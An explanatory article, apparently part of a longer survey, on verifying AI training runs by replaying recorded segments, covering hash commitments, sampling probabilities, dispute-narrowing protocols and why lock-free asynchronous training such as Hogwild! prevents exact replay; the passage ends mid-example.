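# Auditing a training run by re-execution when lock-free asynchronous updates make it non-reproducible

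## Background: training, parallel workers and the reasons for checking a run

Auditing a training run by re-execution means repeating part of the computation that produced an AI model and comparing the result with what the developer reported. The trainer runs the training and makes claims about it, and the auditor checks those claims. Much of the literature calls them the Prover and the Verifier. The repeated computation is called a replay, and it starts from inputs that the trainer recorded. Replay works as a check only if the same inputs lead to the same model. They do not in lock-free asynchronous training, because many processors read and change the same numbers at the same time, in an order that nobody controls or records.

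### Weights and updates

The models in question are neural networks. A neural network is a long mathematical formula containing adjustable numbers, the weights, and a large one has billions of them or more. Training is a search for good values. At each step the computer takes a batch, a small portion of the training data, and works out the loss, a single number that measures how badly the model did on that batch. For a language model, the loss measures how poorly it predicted each next word. Calculus then gives, for every weight, the slope of the loss: how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up a little. The list of all these slopes is the gradient. Moving each weight a short way against its slope should lower the loss, so the basic update is

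$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} - (\text{learning rate}) \times (\text{gradient})$$

where the learning rate is a small number that the developer chooses. Take a model with a single weight, currently 10, and a loss of w²/2, whose slope at any point is simply w. With a learning rate of 0.1 the weight moves to 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 9, and the loss falls from 50 to 40.5. A real run does the same for every weight at once, over and over, with a new batch each time. The procedure has the name stochastic gradient descent (SGD), "stochastic" because each batch is a random sample of the data.

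Most large runs use a refinement of this rule that also takes earlier gradients into account. Adam, a common choice, keeps two running averages for every weight, one of its past gradients and one of their squares. Stored values like these are called the optimizer state. They matter for an audit because the same weights and batch give a different next update if the optimizer state differs. A checkpoint, a saved copy from which the run can be resumed, must therefore include the optimizer state as well as the weights.

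Randomness enters a training run in several places, such as the starting weights and the order of the batches. Most of it doesn't prevent replay, because the random numbers come from a deterministic generator, and anyone who knows its starting value, the seed, can produce them again.

### Synchronous and asynchronous training

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), an early and detailed proposal for checking training runs, describes large-scale training as thousands or millions of gradient updates made by hundreds or thousands of specialised chips over weeks or months. A single chip would be too slow. At 4 × 10^14 operations per second, a plausible sustained rate for a recent data-centre accelerator, it would need about 800 years to perform 10^25 operations. Ten thousand such chips would need about a month if they lost no time to coordination. The weights and optimizer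 state of a large model also do not fit in a single chip's memory.

The simplest way to divide the work is to give every worker (a chip, or a group of chips acting together) a copy of the weights and its own share of the data to process. The workers then have to merge their results.

In synchronous training, all workers compute gradients from the same weights, wait for the slowest to finish, and average their gradients into one update. Suppose two workers share the one-weight model above, and both of their batches give the slope w. With the weight at 10, each worker computes a gradient of 10, so the average is 10 and the weight moves to 9, regardless of how fast either worker runs.

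Waiting for every worker slows training when one lags or a connection stalls. In asynchronous training, each worker applies its update as soon as it is ready, then continues from the current weights. Suppose worker A finishes first and moves the weight from 10 to 9. If worker B read the weight before A's update, its gradient is 10 and it moves the weight to 8. If B read the weight after A's update, its gradient is 9 and it moves the weight to 8.1. Both results are valid, and they differ only because of timing, since the data, learning rate and starting weight are the same. The next update starts from 8 or 8.1, so the difference carries forward into the rest of the run. In lock-free training, workers can also write to the weights at the same time, which leaves even more to chance.

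Synchronous training removes this dependence on timing. A synchronous run may still not repeat bit for bit, because rounding in parallel arithmetic can also vary, but that problem is easier to solve.

### Why outsiders want to check a run

Computing power, or "compute", has become the most prominent lever in AI regulation, according to Ansari (2026) in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a survey of ways to monitor and control AI chips. The EU's AI Act is the main law in force that uses it. In the European Commission's text of the Act, *Article 51* presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), the additions and multiplications that chips perform. Such a model is classed as having "systemic risk", and its provider must assess and mitigate those risks and report serious incidents. *Recital 111*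 explains that a model's full capabilities may become clear only after release, and that compute is one of the available ways to approximate them. The total includes synthetic data generation and fine-tuning (further training of an already trained model) as well as the main pre-training, so an auditor who replayed only the pre-training would miss part of it.

The figures come from the companies themselves. Under *Article 52*, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. The provider also makes the estimate, and the Commission's guidelines let it either track its chip use or calculate operations from the model's architecture, within a 30% margin of error, as PPC Land reported in *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. Under the Act's documentation rules, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces,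 the provider must itself document its training methods and the type and provenance of the data.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information and model access, and to fine providers up to 3% of global annual turnover. However, its *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical dialogue with providers as its "first tool of choice". *Article 92* lets the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement arm, evaluate a model when the provider's information is insufficient. The Commission's procedural rules of July 2026, *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, list what the office may ask to see, including model weights, source code and the infrastructure that hosts the model. The list is open-ended, but it doesn't mention the records of a training run or a repeat of one. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday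 with a 36-person team*, reports that the evaluation unit has only 36 people.

Enforcement in the EU therefore depends mainly on what developers report, which is not unusual. The United States introduced compute reporting by executive order in 2023 but revoked the order in January 2025, and Britain tests models by agreement with their developers. Ansari concluded in April 2026 that none of the three jurisdictions had an independent technical means of verifying reported compute or confirming that developers had disclosed every relevant run. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* argues that without reliable information on how companies trained their models, the AI Office cannot judge whether they are meeting their obligations.

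Rules might govern more than compute. Shavit lists other things an auditor could learn by monitoring training: whether a text dataset contains code for exploiting security flaws, what share of the steps used reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and how well the resulting model performs. Rules could also combine these, for instance by capping a model's performance on some test if it had more than a given amount of reinforcement learning on code. Inspecting a dataset is not enough to enforce a rule on data. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) points out that a developer can present a clean dataset for inspection and train on another, so someone also has to verify that the weights came from the inspected dataset.

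Checking a run would matter more under an agreement between states. In Shavit's account, an outside observer cannot easily tell a beneficial training run from a harmful one, because both need the same hardware and differ at most in code and data. Shavit compares this to uranium, which the same centrifuges can enrich for reactors or for bombs. Since 1970, a treaty with an inspection agency has helped to keep those two uses apart. Shavit models the trainer as a "covert adversary", a party that would gain from breaking the rule but does so only if it can still appear compliant. An audit can deter such a party without making cheating impossible, as long as it makes detection likely enough.

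The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, lists building confidence as a purpose of verification, alongside detecting and deterring violations. A state that keeps its commitments may want a way to prove it. The brief also notes that self-reporting does not remove the need for outside checks. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) examine how the two countries could turn shared safety goals into "concrete, checkable claims", and caution that the available mechanisms vary in maturity.

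### Hashes and commitments

The trainer's records must be fixed before the trainer learns which part of the run the auditor wants to see. Otherwise the trainer could rewrite them, making the check worthless. Giving the auditor all the records in advance would prevent this, but trainers regard their weights and data as trade secrets.

Hashes offer a way round. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, 256 bits in a common standard. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single bit gives an unrelated one. Cryptographers design these functions so that finding two files with the same hash, or working back from a hash to an unknown file, is infeasible in practice. A trainer can therefore publish the hash of a checkpoint while keeping the checkpoint private. If the auditor later asks for the file, the auditor hashes it and compares the result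 with the published string. A hash used in this way is a commitment: it fixes a record without revealing it. (Where an outsider could guess the contents and test the guess, the trainer mixes in a secret random number before hashing.)

One hash can also cover many files. To build a Merkle tree, the trainer hashes each file, then hashes the results together in pairs, repeating until a single hash, the root, remains. In *SciCheck* (2026), a framework for verifying deep learning training, the trainer hashes each epoch's checkpoints into a tree at the end of the epoch and records the root on a ledger. The auditor can later verify one checkpoint against the root without seeing the others.

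A commitment shows only that the record has not changed since publication, and a trainer can commit to an invented record as easily as to a true one. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026), which describes a ledger of committed batches and weights for pricing training data, states that its checks establish the integrity of the record but do not verify that anyone carried out the training correctly. Replay is meant to provide that verification.

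Comparing hashes is enough only when a replay is bit-exact, meaning that it reproduces every bit of the recorded weights. If even one bit out of trillions differs, the two hashes are as dissimilar as those of two unrelated models. The auditor then has to compare the weights themselves and decide how much difference to accept.

### Exact repetition, equal quality and honest reporting

People often use the word "reproducible" without distinguishing three separate questions: whether a run can be repeated exactly, whether a repeat gives an equally good model, and whether the trainer did what it claimed.

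In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026), one party claims that f(x) = y, and a second party can check the claim by computing f(x) again. The paper deals with inference, the running of a finished model, but the same formulation applies to training. In training, x is the starting weights, the optimizer state, the ordered batches and the settings, and y is the resulting weights. If the computation can produce only one y from each x, a mismatch between the claimed and recomputed weights shows that something in the claim or the records is wrong.

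Most engineers care about getting a model of equal quality from each run. Two runs with different seeds usually end with different weights but much the same loss, and either model will do for most purposes. Asynchronous training relies on this tolerance. For an auditor, however, equal quality is weak evidence, because a trainer could add a little forbidden data to a run and still get a model that scores normally. Reuel and colleagues note that even a leading proposal for verifying training data is not robust to small additions, and that a small amount of data can be enough to insert a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers.

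Exact repetition is not a reliable test of whether the trainer's claim about a run is true. An honest asynchronous run will generally not repeat exactly, and a run may repeat to the last bit even though the claim about it is false. For example, chips often redo calculations during training to save memory, which changes the amount of work but need not change the weights. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes an operator who declares a run of 10^25 FLOP when the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. An auditor who replays a declared run perfectly also learns nothing about a second, undeclared run.

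In asynchronous training, the result depends on both x and the schedule s, the order in which the workers' reads and writes actually took effect. The claim becomes f(x, s) = y, but the trainer ordinarily has no record of s. What an auditor can still establish about such a run depends partly on whether trainers can record or fix the schedule with acceptable overhead, so that exact replay works again. It also depends on which weaker comparisons would still expose a trainer who misreported the compute, the data or the method.

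## How an audit by re-execution works

The simplest audit would repeat the whole run and compare the final weights. Shavit gives four reasons why this is unworkable for large models. Trainers would probably refuse to reveal their data, weights and settings. Repeating every run would take as much computation as all the original runs together. Hardware noise would make even two honest repetitions diverge. And a match would not prove that the record was true, since a trainer might construct a false record that ends at the same weights. In the crudest version, the trainer claims that the weights were the random starting point and that no training had happened yet.

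Most proposals therefore replay only short segments of a run.

### Replaying segments

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues introduced segment replay in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021) to let the owner of a stolen model prove having trained it, and to let a company that outsources training check that its contractors did the work. The trainer saves the weights every k steps and records, for each step, the settings, which data items were in the batch, and a hash of those items. An auditor later loads a saved checkpoint, runs k updates on the recorded batches, and measures the distance from the result to the next saved checkpoint. Any distance below an agreed tolerance counts as a match.

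Restarting from a recorded checkpoint keeps small differences from building up. Jia and colleagues measured this on ResNet-20, a small image classifier, which they trained for 200 epochs (passes through the dataset) of 390 steps each. They compared the replay error with the distance between two models trained independently, from different starting weights and with different batches. The error was about 0.1% of that distance when they replayed single steps, but about 96% when they replayed the entire run with the same starting weights and batches. One checkpoint per epoch, which many developers save anyway, was enough to keep the error well below that level.

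The auditor also has to check where the run began. Otherwise a thief could train a stolen model for a few more steps and claim that the stolen weights were a random start. Jia and colleagues use a statistical test to check whether the initial weights look random. On ResNet-20, weights failed the test after about seven updates on average. A run that starts from an existing model needs a proof for that model too.

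To save work, their auditor replays only a fixed number of segments per epoch, choosing those in which the weights moved furthest. It looks there because honest updates tend to be small, while a forger who stitches together unrelated checkpoints leaves large jumps. But a trainer who knows this rule can tell which segments the auditor will skip, and later researchers found forgeries that pass. Newer designs choose at least some of the segments at random.

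### From commitment to comparison

Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *REPLAYAUDIT*, set out a full protocol for a client who pays a provider to fine-tune a language model. It has five phases:

1. Before training, the two sides fix the base model, the settings and the dataset, and publish hashes of them.
2. During training, the trainer writes a record of every step. It covers the state before and after the step, the batch, the loss, the learning rate and the size of the update. Each record includes a hash of the one before, so nobody can alter an early record without changing all the later hashes. Every few steps the trainer also saves a full checkpoint.
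3. After the last step, the trainer seals the run by publishing hashes that cover all the records and the final weights.
4. Only now does the auditor draw the steps to check.
5. For each drawn step, the trainer hands over the nearest earlier checkpoint and the batches and records that follow it. The auditor checks them against the sealed hashes, restores the checkpoint, trains up to the drawn step and compares the outcome with the record.

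To keep the trainer from learning the drawn steps before the seal, the protocol by Xia and colleagues uses the first random number issued after the seal by a public beacon, a service that publishes unpredictable numbers on a schedule. *SciCheck* uses the hash of the next block on a blockchain. *OVIG* (2026) combines a later public number with the trainer's own commitments, and every member of a committee then replays the drawn segments separately. A trainer who can prepare several seals can defeat all of these protections by keeping the one with the most convenient draw, so the auditor must accept only one seal.

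Storing the checkpoints is a practical difficulty, because a checkpoint of a large model may take terabytes and a simple version of the protocol requires the trainer to keep every one until the audit. *SciCheck* avoids most of this storage by drawing the segments to audit after every epoch, so that the trainer can keep those and delete the others.

### Tying the record to the chips

A sealed record could still describe a run that never took place, while the chips did something else. Shavit therefore proposes collecting evidence from the chips themselves. At random moments, the firmware (a chip's built-in control software) would pause the chip, copy the part of the model's weights held in its memory, and log a hash of the copy. The timing must be random because a trainer who knew the schedule could load harmless weights before each copy. Inspectors would later examine a random sample of chips.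 For each logged hash, the trainer would have to produce a training transcript that leads to those weights: the settings (including the random seed), the ordered data batches and the intermediate checkpoints.

The number of inspections looks manageable for the largest runs. Shavit estimates that about 230 inspectors could cover ten million chips worldwide and have a 90% chance of catching any run of 10^25 operations within a month of its end. The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 inspectors in 2021.

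Much more uncertain is whether an auditor can tell a true transcript from a forged one. Shavit calls a protocol that can do so a Proof-of-Training-Transcript and defines it by three conditions:

- It accepts a true transcript with probability above 1 − δ₁, where δ₁ is small.
- The auditor's check takes at most time J.
- No forging method that takes less than time F can produce a substantially different transcript that passes with probability above 1 − δ₂.

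This requires more than Proof-of-Learning does. Proof-of-Learning guards against a model thief, who doesn't have the true transcript and gains little from a forgery that costs more than honest training. A trainer who broke a rule can start from the true transcript, and might willingly pay twice the cost of the run to hide the violation. Shavit leaves finding a protocol that provably meets the definition as an open problem. "Substantially" in the definition means at least a set minimum number of inserted or deleted data points, so a transcript that omits a handful of documents doesn't count as a forgery, even if those documents planted a backdoor.

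Two requirements would make forgery harder. The first is that every run start from weights that a known generator produces from a short seed, so the trainer cannot pass off trained weights as a random start or report one long run as several short ones. The second is that the trainer commit to the settings and batches before training begins, when nobody yet knows which weights the chips will log. It is not obvious how to extend the second requirement to reinforcement learning, where much of the data is generated during the run.

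Replaying even a few steps can expose much of the training data, so confidentiality needs separate protection. Under a formula from Jia and colleagues, an auditor who replayed one 12-step segment in each 390-step epoch, or 3% of the steps, would see 99.8% of the data over 200 epochs. In a run that goes through its data once, the auditor would see 3%. To keep the data confidential, Shavit proposes a "trusted cluster", a set of chips that both parties have reason to trust, with no outside connection and no permanent storage. The auditor enters the hashes and the trainer enters the files. The cluster confirms that they match, replays the segments and outputs only "passed" or "failed". The auditor can then run agreed programs on the transcript, for example to search the data for banned material, without seeing the data.

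Such a cluster may be hard to set up between rivals. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order". It also describes using replay to check a whole data centre rather than a single run, which would address undeclared runs as well. The operator would declare everything the data centre's chips had done, auditors would replay a sample of those jobs, and the operator would then have to show that the remaining chip-hours were too few for a forbidden run.

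### How many steps to draw

Suppose a run has N steps, k of them would fail a replay, and the auditor draws s different steps at random. There are C(N, s) possible draws, where C(N, s) is the number of ways to choose s things from N, and C(N − k, s) of those draws miss every bad step. The chance of catching at least one is therefore

$$P = 1 - \frac{\binom{N-k}{s}}{\binom{N}{s}}$$

Xia and colleagues calculate the chance of detecting one bad step in a run of 200. An auditor who draws ten steps misses the bad one with probability 190/200, so the chance of detection is 5%.

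| Bad steps out of 200 | Chance of detection with 10 draws | Draws needed for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 180 |
| 5 | 22.8% | 74 |
| 10 | 40.9% | 41 |

In a long run, the number of steps an auditor needs to sample depends far more on the share of bad steps than on the run's length. If 1% of the steps are bad, checking about 460 randomly chosen steps gives a 99% chance of detection, whether the run has a hundred thousand steps or ten million. With that sample, the auditor would almost certainly miss a single bad step, such as one poisoned batch, so sampling is better suited to rules that a trainer can break only by falsifying many steps.

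Only the false step itself counts toward k. It alters all the weights that come after it, but later steps pass a replay if the trainer computes them correctly from the altered weights. Because the auditor has to start at a checkpoint, the replay also covers the steps between the checkpoint and the drawn step. For a 200-step run with five skipped updates and a checkpoint every five steps, Xia and colleagues calculate that this raises the chance of covering a skipped update from 22.8% to 55%.

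### Letting the records guide the draw

An auditor might do better by checking unusual steps more often. Xia and colleagues score each step by how unusual its reported loss change and update size are. They then draw about 80% of the sample from the top-scoring 15% of steps and the rest from all the steps not yet drawn. The score only affects which steps are replayed. To pass, a step's replay must match the record bit for bit on the same type of chip and software.

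They tested a prototype on Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights, using LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. The prototype left out two parts of the protocol: it drew its random numbers locally after the seal instead of from a public beacon, and it checked batch hashes without proving that the batches belonged to the agreed dataset. The run had 100 steps, with a checkpoint every five. Before it began, they planted three violations: a false loss report at step 19, a false update size at step 35 and a skipped update at step 51. The auditor drew ten steps at random, passed the first seven it checked and then rejected step 35, where the recorded update size was zero but the replayed one was 0.085. It stopped there, having replayed 34 steps in about 145 seconds, compared with 363 seconds for the training run. Separate checks aimed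 at steps 19 and 51 caught the other two violations, but the random draw would have missed the one at step 19 because none of its replays included that step.

Whether guidance saves time depends on the kind of cheating. On a model with 1.5 billion weights, again over 100 steps, Xia and colleagues worked out how many draws would give a 90% chance of hitting a bad step, and timed audits of that size on an honest run:

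| Violation | Draws, uniform | Draws, guided | Change in audit time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate ×4 at 5 steps | 37 | 12 | −49% |
| Learning rate ×4 at 10 steps | 20 | 6 | −67% |
| 5 skipped updates | 37 | 46 | +38% |

Several of the bad steps scored in the top group because their learning rates had been raised. None of the five skipped updates scored that high, so most of the guided draws went to the wrong steps. Time also falls proportionally less than the number of draws, because each draw requires replaying a stretch of the run and some stretches overlap.

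These savings are close to a best case. The researchers set the number of draws using their knowledge of which steps were bad, which a real auditor would not have. The trainer also writes the reports that guide the draw. When Xia and colleagues replaced the reports at the bad steps with smoothed values, none of those steps ranked in the top group, and guided sampling needed 92 draws, compared with 74 for uniform sampling. Uniform sampling looks like the safer default against a trainer who expects the method.

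### Narrowing a dispute

When a replay and a record disagree, the trainer can reply that the auditor made the mistake. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) adapts a procedure from blockchain research that lets a judge with little computing power settle the dispute. In this procedure, the auditor repeats the entire run. The trainer and the auditor save hashes of their checkpoints at the same intervals, and each build a Merkle tree from the hashes. If the two roots match, every checkpoint matches and the audit is over.

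If the roots differ, the parties use binary search to find the first checkpoint that differs. They compare the hash that covers the first half of the checkpoints. If it matches, the first difference is in the second half, and otherwise it is in the first. They then repeat this within that half. With 1,024 checkpoints, ten comparisons find two neighbouring checkpoints where the earlier matches and the later doesn't. Both parties agree on the state at the earlier checkpoint, so at least one of them went wrong in the stretch that follows, and the judge has to repeat only that stretch. The judge can penalise an auditor for a false alarm, and a trainer who refuses to reveal a hash in time fails the audit.

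*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud et al., 2025) narrows the search to a single operation. A client gives the same job to two or more providers and gets the right result as long as at least one is honest. The providers send all their checkpoint hashes at once rather than using binary search, because fewer than a hundred hashes are quick to send. A referee finds the first hash that differs, and the providers re-run only that segment with more closely spaced checkpoints, repeating this until they reach a single training step. With 20 checkpoints at each level, the extra work is less than 6% of the run. With 100, it is about 1%, but storage for a model with 8 billion weights grows from a few hundred gigabytes to a few terabytes.

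One step of a large model is still too much for a weak referee to compute. The step is a long series of operations, mostly matrix multiplications, and the providers hash the inputs and outputs of each one. The referee again looks for the first mismatch. If the providers disagree about which operation comes next or what its inputs were, the referee can settle the question using the model's specification and the earlier hashes. The referee has to compute something only if the providers agree on the inputs but disagree on the output. It then runs that one operation, which takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model.

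This works only if honest parties get bit-exact results. Otherwise, the search leads the judge to a step where nobody cheated. Srivastava and colleagues note that the procedure would then always fail. Both teams had to develop ways to make different chips produce the same bits.

### What every replay takes for granted

Segment replay and dispute narrowing both treat training as a chain of steps of the form

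$$S_i = T(S_{i-1}, x_i)$$

where S is the complete state of the run, x is the batch and T is the agreed training procedure. The next state depends on the previous state and the next batch, and on nothing else. Jia and colleagues call this the Markov property: the future of a run depends on where it is now and not on how it got there. An auditor can therefore start at step 40,000 without repeating the 39,999 steps before it. It also means that local checks add up. If the starting state is valid and every step follows correctly from the one before, the final weights must be right.

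The equation holds only if S is complete. Xia and colleagues require a checkpoint to contain the weights, Adam's two running averages, the step counters, the position in the learning-rate schedule, the state of the random number generator and the position in the dataset. *SciCheck* also saves the state of the data augmentation, the random changes made to training examples. If a checkpoint lacks any of these, an honest trainer can fail the audit, and a dishonest one could hide a change in the missing part. When Xia and colleagues altered Adam's averages in one copy of an honest run and the data position in another, then sealed the copies again, their auditor rejected both.

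A synchronous run on thousands of chips still fits the equation. Each chip may hold only part of the state, but all the chips finish one update before any of them begins the next. The run therefore has one definite state after every step, which the trainer can save.

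## What lock-free updates leave undetermined

Lock-free asynchronous training does not fit the equation $S_i = T(S_{i-1}, x_i)$. One worker can start an update while others are halfway through theirs, so the run may have no definite state between its first step and its last. *HOGWILD!* (Niu, Recht and colleagues, 2011) introduced the best-known method of this kind, and most of the later theory starts from it.

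### The Hogwild! algorithm

Hogwild! trains one model on a single computer with several cores, processors that can each run their own program. The weights sit in memory that every core can read and change. Programmers normally protect shared values with locks: a core locks a value before changing it, and any other core that needs the value has to wait. Niu and colleagues worked mainly on models whose gradients take very little time to compute, so cores that used locks would spend much of their time waiting. They left the locks out. Each core repeats four steps without regard to the others:

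1. Pick a training example at random.
2. Read the current values of the weights that the example involves.
3. Compute the gradient from those values.
4. For each of those weights, subtract the learning rate times the slope from the value in memory.

By step 4, the value in memory may no longer be the one that the core read in step 2.

Niu and colleagues compared Hogwild! with a method in which the cores take turns to write. On ten cores, Hogwild! took 9.5 seconds to make 20 passes through a collection of Reuters news articles, and the turn-taking method took 61.8 seconds. Both classifiers had a test error of 0.339. On Netflix film ratings, Hogwild! took 301 seconds and had a test error of 0.928, while the turn-taking method took 2,569 seconds and had a test error of 0.927. The researchers compared only speed and error because it didn't matter for their purpose whether the two methods produced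 the same weights.

### Staleness, inconsistent reads and lost updates

Working without locks has three separate effects on a run.

Staleness is the number of updates that other workers apply after a worker reads the weights and before it applies its own update. If four other updates reach memory while a core computes its gradient, that gradient has a staleness of four. It was computed from weights that have since changed. Staleness occurs in every asynchronous method, including those that use locks.

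An inconsistent read can happen because a core reads the weights one at a time. *Asynchronous Parallel Stochastic Gradient for Nonconvex Optimization* (2015) gives an example with two weights, which start at [a, b]. One worker reads a. Before it reads the second weight, another worker changes both to [a′, b′]. The first worker then reads b′ and computes its gradient from [a, b′], a pair of values that memory never held.

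A lost update can happen because a core changes a weight in separate steps. It loads the current value, subtracts, and stores the result. If a second core loads the same value before the first has stored its result, the later store erases the earlier one. Most modern processors can prevent this with an atomic addition, which loads, adds and stores in one indivisible operation. Niu and colleagues assume atomic additions, as do most later analyses. *The Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Asynchronous Shared Memory* (2018) points out that without them, a delayed worker could reset the shared weights to an old state. Atomic additions protect only one weight at a time, so they don't prevent inconsistent reads.

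A system can remove some of these effects and keep others. *Consistent Lock-free Parallel Stochastic Gradient Descent for Fast and Stable Convergence* (2021) describes a lock-free design that preserves consistency, and reports that it often trained faster than Hogwild! did. Its workers still finish in no fixed order. *First Provably Optimal Asynchronous SGD for Homogeneous and Heterogeneous Data* (2026) simplifies its theory by assuming that every read and write is instantaneous and indivisible. That leaves only staleness, which is enough to make the result depend on timing.

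### Two workers and one weight

In the earlier one-weight model with loss w²/2, the slope is w. The weight starts at 1 and the learning rate is 0.1. Workers A and B each make one update, and both batches give the slope w.

| Order of events | Calculation | Final weight |
|---|---|---|
| B reads after A has written | 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, then 0.9 − 0.09 | 0.81 |
| Both read before either writes, and both writes count | 1 − 0.1 − 0.1 | 0.80 |
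| Both read first, and one write erases the other | 1 − 0.1 | 0.90 |

All three results are honest, because the declared procedure allows any of them. (An inconsistent read needs at least two weights, so it can't occur here.)

Which worker goes first doesn't affect the result here because the two batches are alike, but it does when the batches differ. Suppose B's batch instead has the loss (w − 2)²/2, which pulls the weight towards 2. The result is 1.01 if A finishes before B starts and 0.99 if B finishes before A starts. If both workers read the weight before either writes, the result is 1.00 when both updates are kept, and 0.90 or 1.10 when one overwrites the other.

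### How many schedules there are

Without atomic additions, each of these updates takes three memory operations: a read to compute the gradient, then a load and a store to subtract it. The two workers' six operations can interleave in 20 ways. With the original pair of batches, two interleavings give 0.81, six give 0.80 and twelve give 0.90. The interleavings are not equally likely, because computing a gradient usually takes much longer than a load and a store, so two subtractions rarely overlap.

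Atomic additions merge the load and the store. That leaves six possible schedules, of which two give 0.81 and four give 0.80. For p workers that make n updates each to a single weight, the number of schedules is

$$\frac{(2pn)!}{\big((2n)!\big)^p}$$

because each worker performs 2n operations in a fixed order of its own, and the workers' sequences can interleave freely.

| Workers | 1 update each | 5 updates each | 10 updates each |
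|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 184,756 | 1.4 × 10^11 |
| 4 | 2,520 | 4.7 × 10^21 | 2.0 × 10^45 |
| 8 | 8.2 × 10^10 | 2.4 × 10^66 | 3.8 × 10^137 |

An auditor cannot try every schedule, even for eight workers and a few updates. A real model has even more possible schedules, because each worker reads and writes many weights one after another.

Many schedules do lead to the same weights. If no update is lost, the order in which the additions reach memory makes no difference, apart from rounding. What matters is which updates each worker could see when it read. Stich, Mohtashami and Jaggi (2021), in *Critical Parameters for Scalable Distributed Learning with Large Batches and Asynchronous Updates*, express this exactly. The weights that a worker reads before computing update t are

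$$x_t = x_0 - \gamma \sum_{k=0}^{t-1} J_k^t\, g_k$$

where $x_0$ is the starting point, γ is the learning rate and $g_k$ is the gradient of update k. $J_k^t$ is a list of ones and zeros, one for each weight. It has a one where update k had already changed that weight when the worker read it, and a zero where it had not. For a trainer who uses atomic additions, these lists contain everything about the schedule that affects the result, again apart from rounding.

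### What the theory guarantees

Niu and colleagues proved that Hogwild! reaches a low loss under certain conditions. The most important is sparsity, which means that each training example involves only a few of the weights. Film ratings are a good case. The Netflix data contain about 100 million ratings of 17,770 films by 480,189 users, and the model keeps a short list of numbers for each film and each user. A rating involves only the numbers for one film and one user, so two cores that are working on different ratings seldom touch the same weights. Three quantities measure sparsity:

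- Ω is the largest number of weights that any example involves.
- Δ is the largest share of the examples that involve any one weight.
- ρ is the largest share of the examples that have a weight in common with any one example.

For the Netflix data, Δ and ρ are both below 0.3%.

The proof also requires the loss to be strongly convex, which means that it curves upwards everywhere like a bowl and has a single lowest point. The gradients must have a maximum size, and the staleness must never exceed some bound τ. If the learning rate is small enough, the expected loss then comes within any chosen distance of its minimum. The number of updates that this takes grows in proportion to

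$$1 + 6\tau\rho + 6\tau^2\,\Omega\sqrt{\Delta}$$

The expression equals 1 when there is no staleness, and the guarantee is then the same as for one worker. It stays small when the data is sparse and there are few cores, so ten cores can train nearly ten times as fast as one.

Neural networks don't have bowl-shaped losses, and they don't meet the sparsity condition either. Stich and colleagues note that gradients in deep learning are generally not sparse. One batch typically changes nearly every weight. For a fully dense network with a billion weights, Ω is a billion, and Δ and ρ are 1. If the staleness is at most 8, the expression comes to about 3.8 × 10^11. A guarantee that allows for hundreds of billions of times as many updates has no practical use.

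Even for sparse models, the proof covers a simpler algorithm than the one that Niu and colleagues ran. In the proof, a core changes only one randomly chosen weight per example and throws the rest of the gradient away. Mania, Pan and colleagues (2015), in *Perturbed Iterate Analysis for Asynchronous Stochastic Optimization*, point out that it also assumes consistent reads. They analysed the full algorithm by treating it as ordinary SGD, one update after another, in which each worker computes its gradient at slightly wrong weights:

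$$x_{j+1} = x_j - \gamma\, g(x_j + n_j,\ s_j)$$

Here $s_j$ is the training example and $n_j$ is the difference between the weights the worker read and the weights $x_j$ it would have read in a serial run. In the two-worker example with a final weight of 0.80, A's update makes $x_1$ equal to 0.9, but B read 1, so the error $n_1$ is 0.1. B's update then gives 0.9 − 0.1 × (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.80.

Only updates that overlap in time can contribute to the error. If few updates overlap and the learning rate is small, the error is small and the run needs about as many updates as a serial one. This analysis assumes that every write eventually takes effect, so it does not cover lost updates.

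Later work extended the theory towards neural networks. *Taming the Wild* (De Sa, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) dropped the sparsity condition for convex losses. Stich and colleagues also dropped it for non-convex losses, provided that the trainer lowers the learning rate as staleness grows. *Lock-Free Optimization for Non-Convex Problems* (Zhao, Zhang and Li, 2017) allowed for lost updates. Its equation multiplies each gradient by another list of ones and zeros, in which a zero marks a weight where another worker has overwritten the change. Training still makes progress if every change has at least some minimum chance of surviving. These results give some theoretical support for training dense networks without locks.

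### Why the same loss does not mean the same weights

All these guarantees concern how good the result is. For a strongly convex loss, a result close to the minimum also has roughly determined weights, because there is only one lowest point. *New Convergence Aspects of Stochastic Gradient Algorithms* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2018) proves that Hogwild! converges to this point with probability one if the learning rate decreases suitably. Given enough time, two honest runs would then end up close together, but an auditor would learn little from the match, because a run that used the same data in a different order would end at the same point.

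For non-convex losses, the theorems guarantee less. Zhao and colleagues proved that the average squared size of the gradient over a run approaches zero as the run gets longer. Stich and colleagues proved that the run passes through at least one point where the gradient is small. A small gradient means the loss is nearly flat there, which is true at every local minimum but also at a local maximum.

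A small example shows how the schedule can determine which valley the weight ends up in. Let the loss be (w² − 1)²/4, which has minima of zero at w = 1 and w = −1 and a hump between them at w = 0. Its slope is w³ − w. The weight starts at 0, and the learning rate is again 0.1. The slope on A's batch is 1 lower than the average, and the slope on B's batch is 1 higher.

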